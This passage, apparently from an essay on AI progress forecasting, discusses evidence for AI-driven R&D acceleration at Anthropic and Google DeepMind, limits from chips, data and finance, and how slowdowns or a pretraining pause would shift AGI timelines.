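The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI likewise found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before AI agents could do much research.

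This could explain how Anthropic's acceleration began, and METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. METR thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but it bases this view on redacted evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

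Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Google attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

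AI can evidently write most of a company's code without doubling the company's rate of progress. The evidence for a large speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, where outsiders examined internal data, but it covers only one company over one year.

### What could slow the growth

**Chips.** Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. Production can rise quickly for a while. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But if the world's supply keeps growing 2.5x a year and the largest training run grows 5x a year, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. A share of 1% now would reach 100% in under seven years. A company's total computing uses a larger share than its largest run does, so it can't outgrow the chip supply for as long.

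In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power among the tightest limits. Four years of 5x annual growth would take a run from 10²⁶ FLOP to 6 × 10²⁸, within that estimate, or from 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁹, three times the estimate. If Kaplan's figures are typical of the industry, power leaves more room for larger runs than the public compute estimates suggested, although running experiments and serving customers also take electricity.

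**Data.** Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for new text by letting a model practise on problems whose answers a program can check, though it helps less with work that nobody knows how to grade.

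**Finance.** Hutcheson's case study of Anthropic, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that money is probably not the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Revenue has been growing faster than spending on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August.

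Anthropic's compute commitments could cost it up to $750 billion over the coming years, according to Parekh (2026), a newsletter on the company's draft share prospectus. If its compute spending kept growing 4x a year from the present annual rate of about $40 billion, Anthropic would use up that sum by about the start of 2029. It would then be spending $1 trillion a year, and by late 2030 $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces. Growth at this pace must end before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

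### If growth continues, and if it slows

The crossing formula shows how much a slowdown would matter. Suppose that from the end of 2026, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 6x a year. In the first scenario, both rates continue. In the second, budgets stop growing at the start of 2029, and training compute then grows only 1.5x a year as chips get cheaper.

Slower growth in research compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. If algorithmic progress keeps pace with growth in labour and compute, and labour doubles every year, Tadepalli's formula implies that the annual gain from algorithms would roughly halve in log terms, from 6x to about 2.4x, as in the last column.

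| Effective compute AGI needs, compared with the end of 2026 | Growth continues | Compute slows in 2029, algorithms do not | Compute and algorithms both slow in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times more | Early 2029 | Early 2029 | Early 2029 |
| A million times more | Early 2031 | Early 2032 | Mid-2034 |
| A billion times more | Early 2033 | Spring 2035 | Late 2039 |

The slowdown hardly affects a forecast of AGI by 2029, because most of the compute growth behind that forecast comes before the slowdown, but it delays a forecast for 2033 by as much as seven years. People who expect AGI soon therefore have less reason to care whether the boom lasts into the 2030s.

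If Kaplan's account is typical, developers' research compute matters more than the size of their largest run. In the other division of the same 30x growth, 2x comes from training compute and 15x from algorithms. Slowing growth in training compute to 1.5x then delays the millionfold date by only about two months. If the pace of algorithmic progress also halves, the delay is about two years.

Automated research could offset this. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress after 2029, it would cancel the halving and return the dates in the last column to those in the column before. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much research labour with the same compute. Cotra expects each new improvement to take more work to find, so the labour needed would then rise.

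A deliberate limit on training would have a different effect from a shortage of compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that if developers stop pretraining better models but continue their research, they accumulate better algorithms without using them. When the limit ends, capabilities could quickly return close to the earlier trend. A temporary limit could therefore delay AGI by years if AGI would otherwise arrive during the limit, but by much less if it would arrive well afterwards. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models by improving only the later stages of training, in which case even a lasting limit on pretraining might not prevent one.

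Slower growth would also change how likely AGI is in any given year. In the example, each tenfold increase in effective compute takes about eight months before 2029 and, if algorithmic progress slows too, 21 months afterwards. Someone who thinks each increase is equally likely to produce AGI should therefore give a year of fast growth about 2.6 times the probability of a year after the slowdown.
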